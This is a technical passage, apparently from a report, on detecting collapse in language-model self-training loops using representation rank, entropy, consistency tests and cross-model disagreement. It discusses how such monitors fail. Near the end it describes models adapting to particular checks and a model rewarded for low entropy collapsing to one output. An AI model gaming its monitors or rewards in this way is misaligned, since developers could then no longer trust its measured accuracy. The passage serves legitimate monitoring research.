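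Once the developer has an answer key for a set of mathematics questions, a program can use it to grade every later checkpoint. Essays and open-ended advice need someone to judge the new responses from each checkpoint, so ten rounds with 400 prompts would require 4,000 judgements. If any anchor questions were accidentally used in training, the model would become more confident on them for the same reason as on everything else, and they would no longer represent the questions it hasn't seen.

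## Changes inside the network

Entropy and confidence describe a model's outputs. A developer with the model's weights can also examine the calculations that produce those outputs. A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in every layer. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden representation. In the last layer, the hidden representation of the most recent token determines the probability of each possible next token.

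Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so 1,000 prompts give a cloud of 1,000 points. The measures below describe the cloud's shape or position without using labels. Most rely on the assumption that a model's representations vary along fewer directions as the model gets worse.

### Measuring a cloud of points

The eigenvalues of a cloud's covariance matrix give its variance along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. Effective rank estimates how many of those directions the cloud really uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then calculate

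effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

This is the exponential of the entropy formula, applied to directions instead of tokens. Here are two clouds with the same total variance:

| Eigenvalues | Shares | Effective rank | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | −4.6 |

Both clouds extend in four directions, so their ordinary rank is 4, but the second is close to a line.

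Definitions of effective rank vary, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) apply the formula to singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. That would give the second cloud an effective rank of 2.2 instead of 1.2. They used the measure to choose among image models trained without labels. Within a single training method, models with higher effective rank were generally more accurate, though the best model didn't always have the highest rank. They advise against using it to compare different methods.

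The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and it reflects the cloud's volume. Researchers often calculate it for the Gram matrix, which is like the covariance matrix but is computed without subtracting the mean or dividing by the number of points. Halving all four eigenvalues in the first cloud would leave its effective rank at 3.6 but lower its log-determinant by 2.8. The log-determinant is also far more sensitive than effective rank to directions that have nearly vanished.

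Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, measures drift by averaging the hidden representations of a fixed anchor set at each checkpoint. Drift is the squared distance between this average and the one at the previous checkpoint, divided by the squared length of the previous average. If the average moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the drift is 1/25, or 0.04. Zhang treats falling drift as a warning, but drift would also fall in a model that has finished learning.

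All three measures use activations. The weights seem less informative because *GRRR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely change the singular values of weight matrices, even when the resulting models behave differently.

### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

Interest in rank as a warning sign comes partly from reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots. Researchers had found that networks that estimate future rewards lose rank during training. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found the same loss in networks that choose actions, trained with the popular method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Their measure, feature rank, is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer.

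Feature rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. More passes over each batch of data made performance collapse sooner.

PPO's clipping limit, which stops an example from contributing once its action's probability has moved far enough, is supposed to prevent sudden collapses. But the limit applies to each situation separately. If feature rank falls to 1, the features of any two situations x and y are multiples of each other:

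φ(y) = α φ(x)

An update that makes an action more likely in x then also makes it more likely in y if α is positive, and less likely if α is negative. After the action's probability in x has reached its limit, updates from y can keep pushing it further. Moalla and colleagues proved this for a case with two situations and two actions. In full training runs, they found that probabilities went furthest past the limit around the time rank collapsed. At higher ranks, they found no significant correlation between rank and how far probabilities went past the limit.

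This study provides the best argument for looking inside a network, because policy entropy stayed high throughout the collapse. The neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the network gave the same nearly uniform distribution over actions in every situation. An alarm for falling entropy would not have gone off, but feature rank clearly showed the collapse.

Lower rank wasn't always worse, though. In two games, sharing layers between the action network and the reward-estimating network reduced the action network's highest feature ranks but improved the worst runs. In Atari games, the danger seemed to begin at single-digit ranks, but that threshold may not apply to other tasks. The study used small networks, none of them transformers, that learned from true rewards. GRPO uses a similar clipping rule, so the mechanism could matter for language models, but the study didn't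 test that.

### Healthy training can also lower effective rank

Li and colleagues followed an eight-billion-parameter language model through three stages of training. Its effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with true rewards. After 2,400 steps of that last stage, the model solved more AMC 2023 problems within 16 attempts than before, but fewer within 256. The fall in rank therefore accompanied both an improvement and a loss of variety, as a fall in entropy often does.

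Rank can also fall because of real damage. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model retrained on time series, such as sensor readings. Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 as its perplexity rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means the model predicts real text less well.

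A developer who sees rank falling would need to know how far it falls in healthy runs of the same kind. Training a copy of the model with correct answers on a similar task could provide that baseline.

### SIGMA

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang et al., 2026) uses the log-determinant to track a model that trains on its own text. A separate, fixed sentence encoder converts each response into a vector of 384 numbers, and SIGMA measures the spread of those vectors, not of the model's hidden representations. It is therefore a measure of output diversity that responds to meaning as well as wording, and it works even when the model's weights are secret.

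Calculating the spread of every response would be expensive, so SIGMA bounds it from a sample. If G_A is the Gram matrix of the sampled responses and G is that of all the responses, then

det G_A ≤ det G ≤ (λ₁ + β)(λ₂ + β)…(λₘ + β)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of G_A, m is 384, and β is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the responses left out. β is unknown, but if no vector has a squared length above 1, it can't exceed the number of responses left out. This makes the upper bound safe but often very loose.

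The more useful score assumes that the sampled responses are typical of the rest. The determinant grows with the number of vectors even if their spread stays the same, so Gu and colleagues correct for sample size:

score = ln det(G_A + δI) − m ln n

where n is the number of sampled responses and δ is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. The correction matters. Without it, doubling the sample would raise the score by 384 × ln 2, or 266, which is more than the entire decline in one of their two experiments.

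Both experiments started with OPT-125M, a small language model, and 1,000 passages of technical writing. In each generation, the model wrote a continuation of every passage and then trained only on the continuations. In the first experiment, training restarted from the original model each time. In the second, it continued from the previous generation's model, as most self-training loops do. The table gives the change in score since the start.

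| Generation | Restarting from the original | Continuing from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing by 384 gives the average change in the logarithm of an eigenvalue. By generation 50, a typical eigenvalue had shrunk by about a third in the restarting loop and by 98% in the continuing one. Carrying the weights forward made the contraction much worse.

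The score is less convincing as an early warning. The two loops looked much the same until about generation 6, and the score in the continuing loop later rebounded several times. At generation 35, an observer could have concluded that this loop had largely recovered. Gu and colleagues report only one run of each setting and didn't measure accuracy, so their results can't show whether the score fell before the model got worse at anything. Both loops contracted, so there is no healthy loop for estimating false alarms. A simpler measure, the distinct-n-gram ratio for word pairs, also did well in the restarting loop, where it fell from 0.73 to 0.33 and had a correlation of 0.93 with the SIGMA score. In the continuing loop, the ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.25 but barely correlated with the score.

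Gu and colleagues also track a second score based on the upper bound, and suggest that disagreement between the two scores is a sign of early collapse. In the continuing loop, the second score jumped to +1,921 in generation 19 and ended near zero. They attribute the jump to a few dominant directions growing, but each direction contributes only a logarithm to the score, so this can't fully explain a value of 1,921. A change in the number of responses left out of the sample, which sets the bound, seems a more likely cause.

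### The silent collapse study

Zhang tested the claim of early warning more directly by training a small transformer over several generations on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The share of training text written by the previous generation's model rose from zero to 100% over the first four generations. Zhang tracked perplexity on real stories, as well as drift and the average entropy of the model's predictions on an anchor set of 2,000 prompts.

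The warning came when entropy fell below half its starting value, with drift as an additional test where entropy was ambiguous. Collapse came when perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered. In five runs, the median warning was at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came before collapse in all five.

The reported spread doesn't quite fit that last claim. The middle half of the warnings came between generations 4 and 6, while the middle half of the collapses all came at generation 6. Under the usual definitions of quartiles, the warning in at least one run must have come in the same generation as the collapse or later.

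Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on text from Wikipedia. One loop ran without intervention, one always included 10% real text, and one used a regulator that reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell.

| Generation | Free loop: entropy | Free loop: perplexity | 10% real: entropy | 10% real: perplexity | Regulated: entropy | Regulated: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
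| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 | 2.80 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 | 2.63 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 | 2.51 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 | 2.46 | 21.0 |

The free loop's entropy fell below 1.74, half its starting value, in generation 4, three generations before the loop met the definition of collapse. This apparent lead exists mostly because the entropy alarm goes off at a 50% fall, while the perplexity alarm requires a fivefold rise. Perplexity had already more than doubled from its low of 23.0 by generation 4, and an alarm set at 1.5 times that low would also have gone off in generation 4.

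The loop with 10% real text produced a false alarm. Its entropy fell below 1.74 in generation 2 and then recovered, and its perplexity ended slightly better than it began. The 1.5-times perplexity alarm would not have gone off in this run, although it is easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the results.

A stricter entropy alarm doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold that catches the one collapse in these three runs before perplexity doubles also raises a false alarm. The free loop's entropy had fallen by 24% in generation 2, when its perplexity was at its best, while the healthy regulated loop's entropy eventually fell by 29%. An alarm at a 35% fall would have distinguished the free loop from the regulated one and given one generation of warning, but it would still have raised a false alarm for the loop with 10% real text.

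### Recovery and regulation

Zhang also argues that a model becomes harder to repair before its decline is visible. To test this, Zhang took four checkpoints from one TinyStories run and trained each on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table shows perplexity afterwards.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
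| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With little real text, the generation 8 checkpoint recovered much less than the earlier ones, which is a good reason to stop a failing loop promptly. But the generation 4 checkpoint recovered better than the generation 2 checkpoint in every column, even though the warning typically appeared at generation 4. With the largest repair budget, the generation 2 checkpoint recovered least of all. Repair became harder only at generation 6, when the collapse usually became visible.

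The regulator multiplies the planned share of synthetic text by the square of the ratio of the previous generation's entropy to its initial value, with a minimum multiplier of 0.2. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its initial value, the model gets about half the planned share. The regulator prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs, with an average final perplexity of 11.9, compared with about 190 million for the unregulated loops.

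However, a fixed mix with 27% synthetic text, the regulator's average, did slightly better, at 10.9. Randomly shuffling the regulator's adjustments gave 11.6. The benefit therefore came from using less synthetic text, and responding to entropy added nothing measurable. Zhang points out that a developer wouldn't know the right fixed share in advance and that an adaptive rule might do better when conditions change. That is plausible, but the experiments kept conditions constant.

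These language experiments also measure perplexity instead of performance on a task. Perplexity rises when a model assigns less probability to the words people wrote, which can happen without any change in how many problems it solves. An experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs did measure accuracy. A classifier trained on its own pseudo-labels for up to 25 generations, and its entropy fell before its accuracy did. But the procedure sharpened the pseudo-labels in every generation, so entropy would probably have fallen whether or not the classifier was getting worse.

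### A shift shared by every representation

Training can cause damage other than lost spread. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied training on ranked responses, which is similar to the updates in self-rewarding loops, except that the rankings came from outside the model. A Llama model learned to pick the best of four unseen responses 99.5% of the time, but almost everything it wrote had degenerated into repeating a single meaningless token, "textt".

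The researchers traced this to a vector that training had added to nearly every hidden representation. The vector shifted the scores of good and bad responses by almost the same amount, so it barely affected the difference between the scores, which was all the training objective measured. Adding the vector to the original model reproduced the collapse on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. This is unusually strong evidence that an internal change caused a collapse.

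Effective rank would miss a perfectly uniform shift, because computing the covariance matrix subtracts the mean. Zhang's drift measure would register the movement, but a steady shift wouldn't produce the falling drift that Zhang treats as a warning. It is more useful to measure the total shift since the start of training and see which tokens it makes more likely. In seven of nine models with regular snapshots, the token that eventually took over was among the eight the shift favoured most beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps earlier.

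The length of the shift alone would be a poor alarm, because it reached 114 in a run where no token took over and only 84 in a comparable run where one did. A large shift towards one token isn't decisive either, since one small Llama model had such a shift and still wrote almost as fluently as before. The researchers identified the early signs only after the runs had finished, when they knew which token to look for.

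### Confident errors that leave diversity intact

If a model starts to skip the subtraction in every problem like the divisibility example, but otherwise solves problems in as many ways as before, its representations could remain just as spread out. Rotating a cloud of points leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so effective rank and the log-determinant can't show whether the representations have moved from right answers to wrong ones.

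A probe can use more of the information in the cloud of representations. It is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish right answers from wrong ones by their representations. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple probe predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. But *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that such signals transfer poorly from one dataset to another.

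*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines which errors a probe can detect. The researchers asked models to complete factual statements and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. An associated error draws on something the model has learned about the subject, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived for years. An unassociated error is closer to a guess about an unfamiliar person. They told the two apart by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed.

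The table gives results for a Llama model as the AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's representation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

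Part of the gap comes from the sorting, because an error went into the first group only if it depended on the subject at least as much as the average right answer. Still, the best probe reached 0.69 where the answer's probability was useless, so the representations contained some information about these errors that the probability did not.

Cheang and colleagues found that the model's predictions were about as concentrated for associated errors as for right answers. The recurring wrong answers that majority voting reinforces probably resemble associated errors more than scattered guesses, so a probe would be weakest on the errors that matter most in a self-training loop. Like a calibration curve, a probe also describes only the checkpoint it was fitted on. Cheang and colleagues used models that had finished training, so even the 0.69 comes from more favourable conditions than a self-training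 loop would offer.

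## Consistency and metamorphic tests

Training a probe requires labelled answers, but many correct answers are logically related in ways we can check without labels. For example, we can check whether a program gives the same result for the square of 317 and the square of −317 without knowing the correct value.

Software testers use metamorphic testing when a program's correct output is unknown or impractical to work out, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. They run the program on two or more related inputs and check whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct program across several inputs and their outputs. A violation therefore reveals a fault, but passing the test doesn't show that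 the outputs are correct, because wrong outputs can also satisfy the relation.

Three kinds of relation are useful for language models:

- **Equivalence:** Paraphrasing a question should leave the answer unchanged. "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5?" has the same answer as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2, of 5 or of both?"
- **Required difference:** Negating a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 not prime?" can't both be true.
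- **Arithmetic constraint:** The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. A model that gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 55% chance has made a mistake somewhere.

### The half-violation bound

Consistency violations put a lower limit on a model's error rate. If a model answers N pairs of equivalent questions, each with one right answer, and its two answers differ in V of the pairs, then at least V of its 2N answers are wrong, and its error rate on those questions is at least V/(2N).

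1. Two different answers can't both be right, so each of the V pairs contains at least one wrong answer.
2. The model has therefore given at least V wrong answers.
3. It has given 2N answers in total, so its average error rate is at least V/2N, which is half the violation rate.

If 200 of 1,000 pairs disagree, at least 200 of the 2,000 answers (10%) are wrong. More generally, if a valid relation links n answers, the error rate is at least the violation rate divided by n.

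The lower limit applies to the error rate averaged over both versions of the questions, so in principle all the errors could be in the paraphrases. There is no corresponding upper limit, because a model with no violations could still be wrong every time.

Some apparent violations are invalid. A paraphrase may change the meaning of a question, or the software that compares the answers may treat "unknown" and "the passage does not say" as different. If v is the rate of apparent violations and t is the share of them that are valid, the error rate is at least tv/2.

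### How many violations are valid

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the metamorphic relations 18% of the time. The rate ranged from zero to 80% depending on the metamorphic relation. GPT-4 had the lowest average, at 14%.

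*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives a simple example from the same software. GPT-4o was given a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to name geological features formed by glaciers. It correctly answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" after the software added random spaces to the input.

The researchers also checked a sample of violations by hand. The 2025 paper's introduction reports 937 violations, around 60% of them valid, but its results section reports 967 and 62%. The second count fits the sampling plan better, since three violations from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and relation would make 972.

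With the 62% figure, and treating each test as a pair of answers, the lower bound on the share of wrong answers is 0.18 × 0.62 / 2, or about 5.6%. This estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample gave every combination equal weight, however many violations it produced, and the share of invalid violations ranged from zero to 70% between combinations. The most common cause of invalid violations was a change to the input that altered its meaning, as when the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul".

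The datasets came with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could compare the violations with accuracy on the original inputs.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, more than six times the lower bound. That 37% is somewhat too high because the answer key for the fourth task lists only one relation where several may be correct. But the gap between the error rate and the bound is also large when models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with only three possible answers. The original answer was wrong in 29% of those tests, and the violation rate was 17%, so the lower bound can't exceed half of that, 8.5%, even if every violation was valid.

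A violation is also weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong. The original answer was wrong in 48% of the tests with a violation and 34% of those without one. Only 28% of the failed tests failed every time when the researchers repeated them until each had run ten times. A developer therefore learns more by comparing violation rates between checkpoints than by looking at single failures. Each test takes only two or three model calls, so running thousands per checkpoint is affordable.

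Formal logic can reduce the number of invalid violations. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites logic problems with rules that preserve their meaning, such as replacing "all birds can fly" with "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and then uses a language model to translate the result into English. The six models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers, especially when rewriting renamed the things and properties in a problem or changed the form of its conclusion. An audit suggested that few of the violations were invalid. When nearly all violations are valid, the lower limit on the error rate is close to half the violation rate.

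### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Consistency tests are most valuable when no answer key could exist. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Nobody can say exactly how good a position is, but rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling shouldn't change its value. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotations and reflections changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An automated search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

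They also asked language models to forecast future events. The table shows how often forecasts broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
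| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of running totals and records never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. The special instruction improved the result only on the rule it targeted.

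The half-violation bound doesn't apply to forecasts, because a probability isn't simply right or wrong. But removing an inconsistency can still guarantee a better score. If the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each improves their average Brier score by d²/4, whether or not A occurs. For example, giving both 60% produces an average score of 0.26 either way, while giving both 50% produces 0.25.

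In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured a similar cost, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This let them compare ten checks on one scale. They then tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate, using questions whose outcomes had since become known. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions based on news articles.

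Some checks were much more informative than others. The check that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. The check that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

These correlations are across different language models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They don't show whether a single model's consistency follows its accuracy as training changes it, which is what matters in a self-training loop. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

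### Semantic entropy

The simplest equivalence test is to ask the same question repeatedly. If the answers are numbers, a program can compare them directly, but answers in sentences may express the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
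2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model built for that purpose.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 0.90. For numerical answers, semantic entropy is the same as answer entropy.

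Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. However, semantic entropy can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one example, it separated answers that gave the exact launch date of a television service from one that gave only the year.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change from one attempt to the next. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

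### A model that always gives the same wrong answer

Systematic errors are common even without self-training. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of a small Llama model's false answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that models repeated in all of 15 further samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, no better than guessing. This gap follows almost directly from how they defined the two groups. More worryingly, they found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

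Paraphrasing a question exposes some errors that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two models had answered incorrectly and tried about ten versions of each, along with different instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one attempt produced the right answer. For another 36%, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt. An equivalence test could still detect some of that 36%, because the wrong answers to a question may differ from one another.

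The 36% fell to 4% when the researchers added an instruction allowing the models to answer "I don't know". But majority-vote training would probably weaken this signal, because an occasional "I don't know" loses the vote and earns no reward.

Training for agreement also turns varying errors into repeated ones. Earlier, a worked example followed a question on which majority-vote training raised the share of a wrong answer from 40% to 97%. Suppose the model answers a paraphrase with the same probabilities, and its less common wrong answers never match one another. Then the equivalence test would give these results:

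| Full updates | Pairs that disagree | Lower limit on error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 38% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 92% |
| 4 | 5% | 3% | 99% |

The bound holds in every row but becomes less useful as the model gets worse. A falling violation rate in such a loop, like a rising reward, is not evidence about accuracy. A rising rate is more informative because it raises the minimum number of errors.

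Some loops train directly on these signals. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a label-free method that trains a model to minimise semantic entropy, and other methods reward agreement between paraphrases. At the extreme, a model that ignores its input and always gives the same output would pass every equivalence test. This happened in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), where a small model rewarded for low token-level entropy ended up answering every prompt with the same character.

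### Relations that catch consistent errors

A relation that requires answers to differ can detect a model that ignores its input. A relation can usually detect a consistent error in reasoning only if the related question makes the model reach the answer by a different method. The table applies four relations to two faulty models. One never subtracts the overlap in the divisibility example, and the other answers "70" to every question.

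| Relation | Forgets the overlap | Always answers 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase has the same answer | 70 and 70: passes | 70 and 70: passes |
| Counting up to 200 instead of 100 doubles the answer | 70 and 140: passes | 70 and 70: fails |
| Numbers divisible by 2 or 5, plus those divisible by neither, make 100 | 70 + 40: fails | 70 + 70: fails |
| Multiples of 2 plus multiples of 5 equal "2 or 5" plus "both" | 50 + 20 and 70 + 10: fails | 70 + 70 and 70 + 70: passes |

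The third relation catches the first model only if the model directly counts the numbers divisible by neither, for example by their last digits. If it subtracts 70 from 100 instead, it gets 30 and passes. The fourth relation catches the model as long as the model can count the multiples of 10.

The best relation depends on the task. The fourth relation is a counting version of one of Paleka and colleagues' forecasting checks, but their version correlated with the Brier score at only 0.20 and 0.02. A forecaster that always gave 50% would pass that check and six of their other nine. The same forecaster would fail the check with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

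No set of relations can detect a false answer that is consistent with all of a model's other answers. A model that consistently gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace can also give Illinois as his birth state and answer "no" when asked whether he was born in Hawaii. These answers are consistent with each other but false. Fewer such errors are possible in mathematics because a wrong result conflicts with many others, but a test detects the error only if it includes a question that exposes one of those conflicts.

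### Rotating relations between rounds

Improvement on one check often doesn't carry over to others, so developers should keep the relations they use for monitoring out of the reward and out of the filter that selects training data. Choosing checkpoints by their violation rates is weaker optimisation, but over many rounds it could also favour models that happen to do well on those particular tests.

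Rotating the checks makes this less likely. Paleka and colleagues suggest picking checks at random for each question, or having another model look for checks that the forecaster will fail. For a self-training loop, a developer could keep a large pool of relations, starting with the 191 that Cho and colleagues collected, and draw a few after each checkpoint is final. Each draw should include relations that require the answer to change and relations that connect several answers by arithmetic. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase will pass paraphrase tests even if they change every round.

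The main complication is that some relations are much harder to satisfy than others. Cho and colleagues found violation rates of 12% for adding spaces and 27% for adding a negation, so switching from the first to the second would look like a sudden decline. To correct for this, the developer can run each new set of relations on both the current checkpoint and the starting model:

| Round | Relation drawn | Starting model | Current checkpoint | Change |
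|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Added spaces | 12% | 16% | +4 points |
| 4 | Added negation | 27% | 26% | −1 point |

In this invented example, the current checkpoint's violation rate rises from 16% to 26%, but the comparison with the starting model has improved. With 1,000 pairs per round, a violation rate near 18% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so small changes could be due to chance.

None of these studies tried rotation in a self-training loop, so how well it works there is unknown. It should be best at revealing a model that has adapted to particular checks. In such a model, violations would decrease for relations that had influenced training but stay level or increase for new ones. GPT-4 showed this pattern when it considered the opposite question, becoming more consistent about negation but less consistent about paraphrases.

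## Disagreement with independent models

A model that consistently gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace can pass consistency tests, but it will disagree with a second model that has learned the right answer. Developers can therefore check a self-training loop against a model from outside the loop. They have to measure how independent the two models' errors are, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

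### The disagreement inequality

Suppose the model in training and a checker answer the same questions, each of which has exactly one right answer. Let D be the share of questions on which their answers differ, e the model's error rate, and c the checker's error rate.

1. Wherever the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong.
2. The share of disagreements therefore can't exceed the two error rates combined, so D ≤ e + c.
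3. Rearranging gives e ≥ D − c.

If the two disagree on 30% of questions and the checker errs on 10%, the model errs on at least 20%. There is also an upper limit. Whenever the model is wrong, either the checker disagrees with it or the checker has given the same wrong answer, so e ≤ D + c, which is 40% here. The true figure depends on how the errors overlap:

| Share of questions | No shared errors | Checker's errors all shared |
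|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Only the checker is wrong | 10% | 0% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0% | 10% |
| Disagreement | 30% | 30% |
| Model's error rate | 20% | 40% |

A developer can measure c by grading the checker once on labelled questions. Unlike a calibration curve, this figure doesn't become outdated as the model trains, because the checker never changes. It can become outdated when the questions change. In *R-Zero*, 37% of the third round's pseudo-labels disagreed with GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o was wrong on 10% of those questions, at least 27% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. If it was wrong on 20% because the questions had become harder, the minimum falls to 17%.

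Disagreement can also flag individual answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model answer the same questions and compared the answers. On school mathematics problems, disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.73 for semantic entropy. These figures are averages over only those pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points, which probably helped. A method that needs less computation, measuring how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model, reached only 0.62 on the same problems.

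### Agreement-on-the-line

Two methods from research on image classifiers deal with inputs on which the models' error rates are unknown. Both assume the developer has labelled data from an original source and unlabelled data from a new one.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, started from an earlier finding. When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often fall on a straight line:

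Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a and b are constants. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks usually follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit a and b to the agreement rates and use them to convert each network's original accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

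On photographs with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. This line predicts 80.9% accuracy in fog for a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs, while the line fitted to true accuracies predicts 80.0%.

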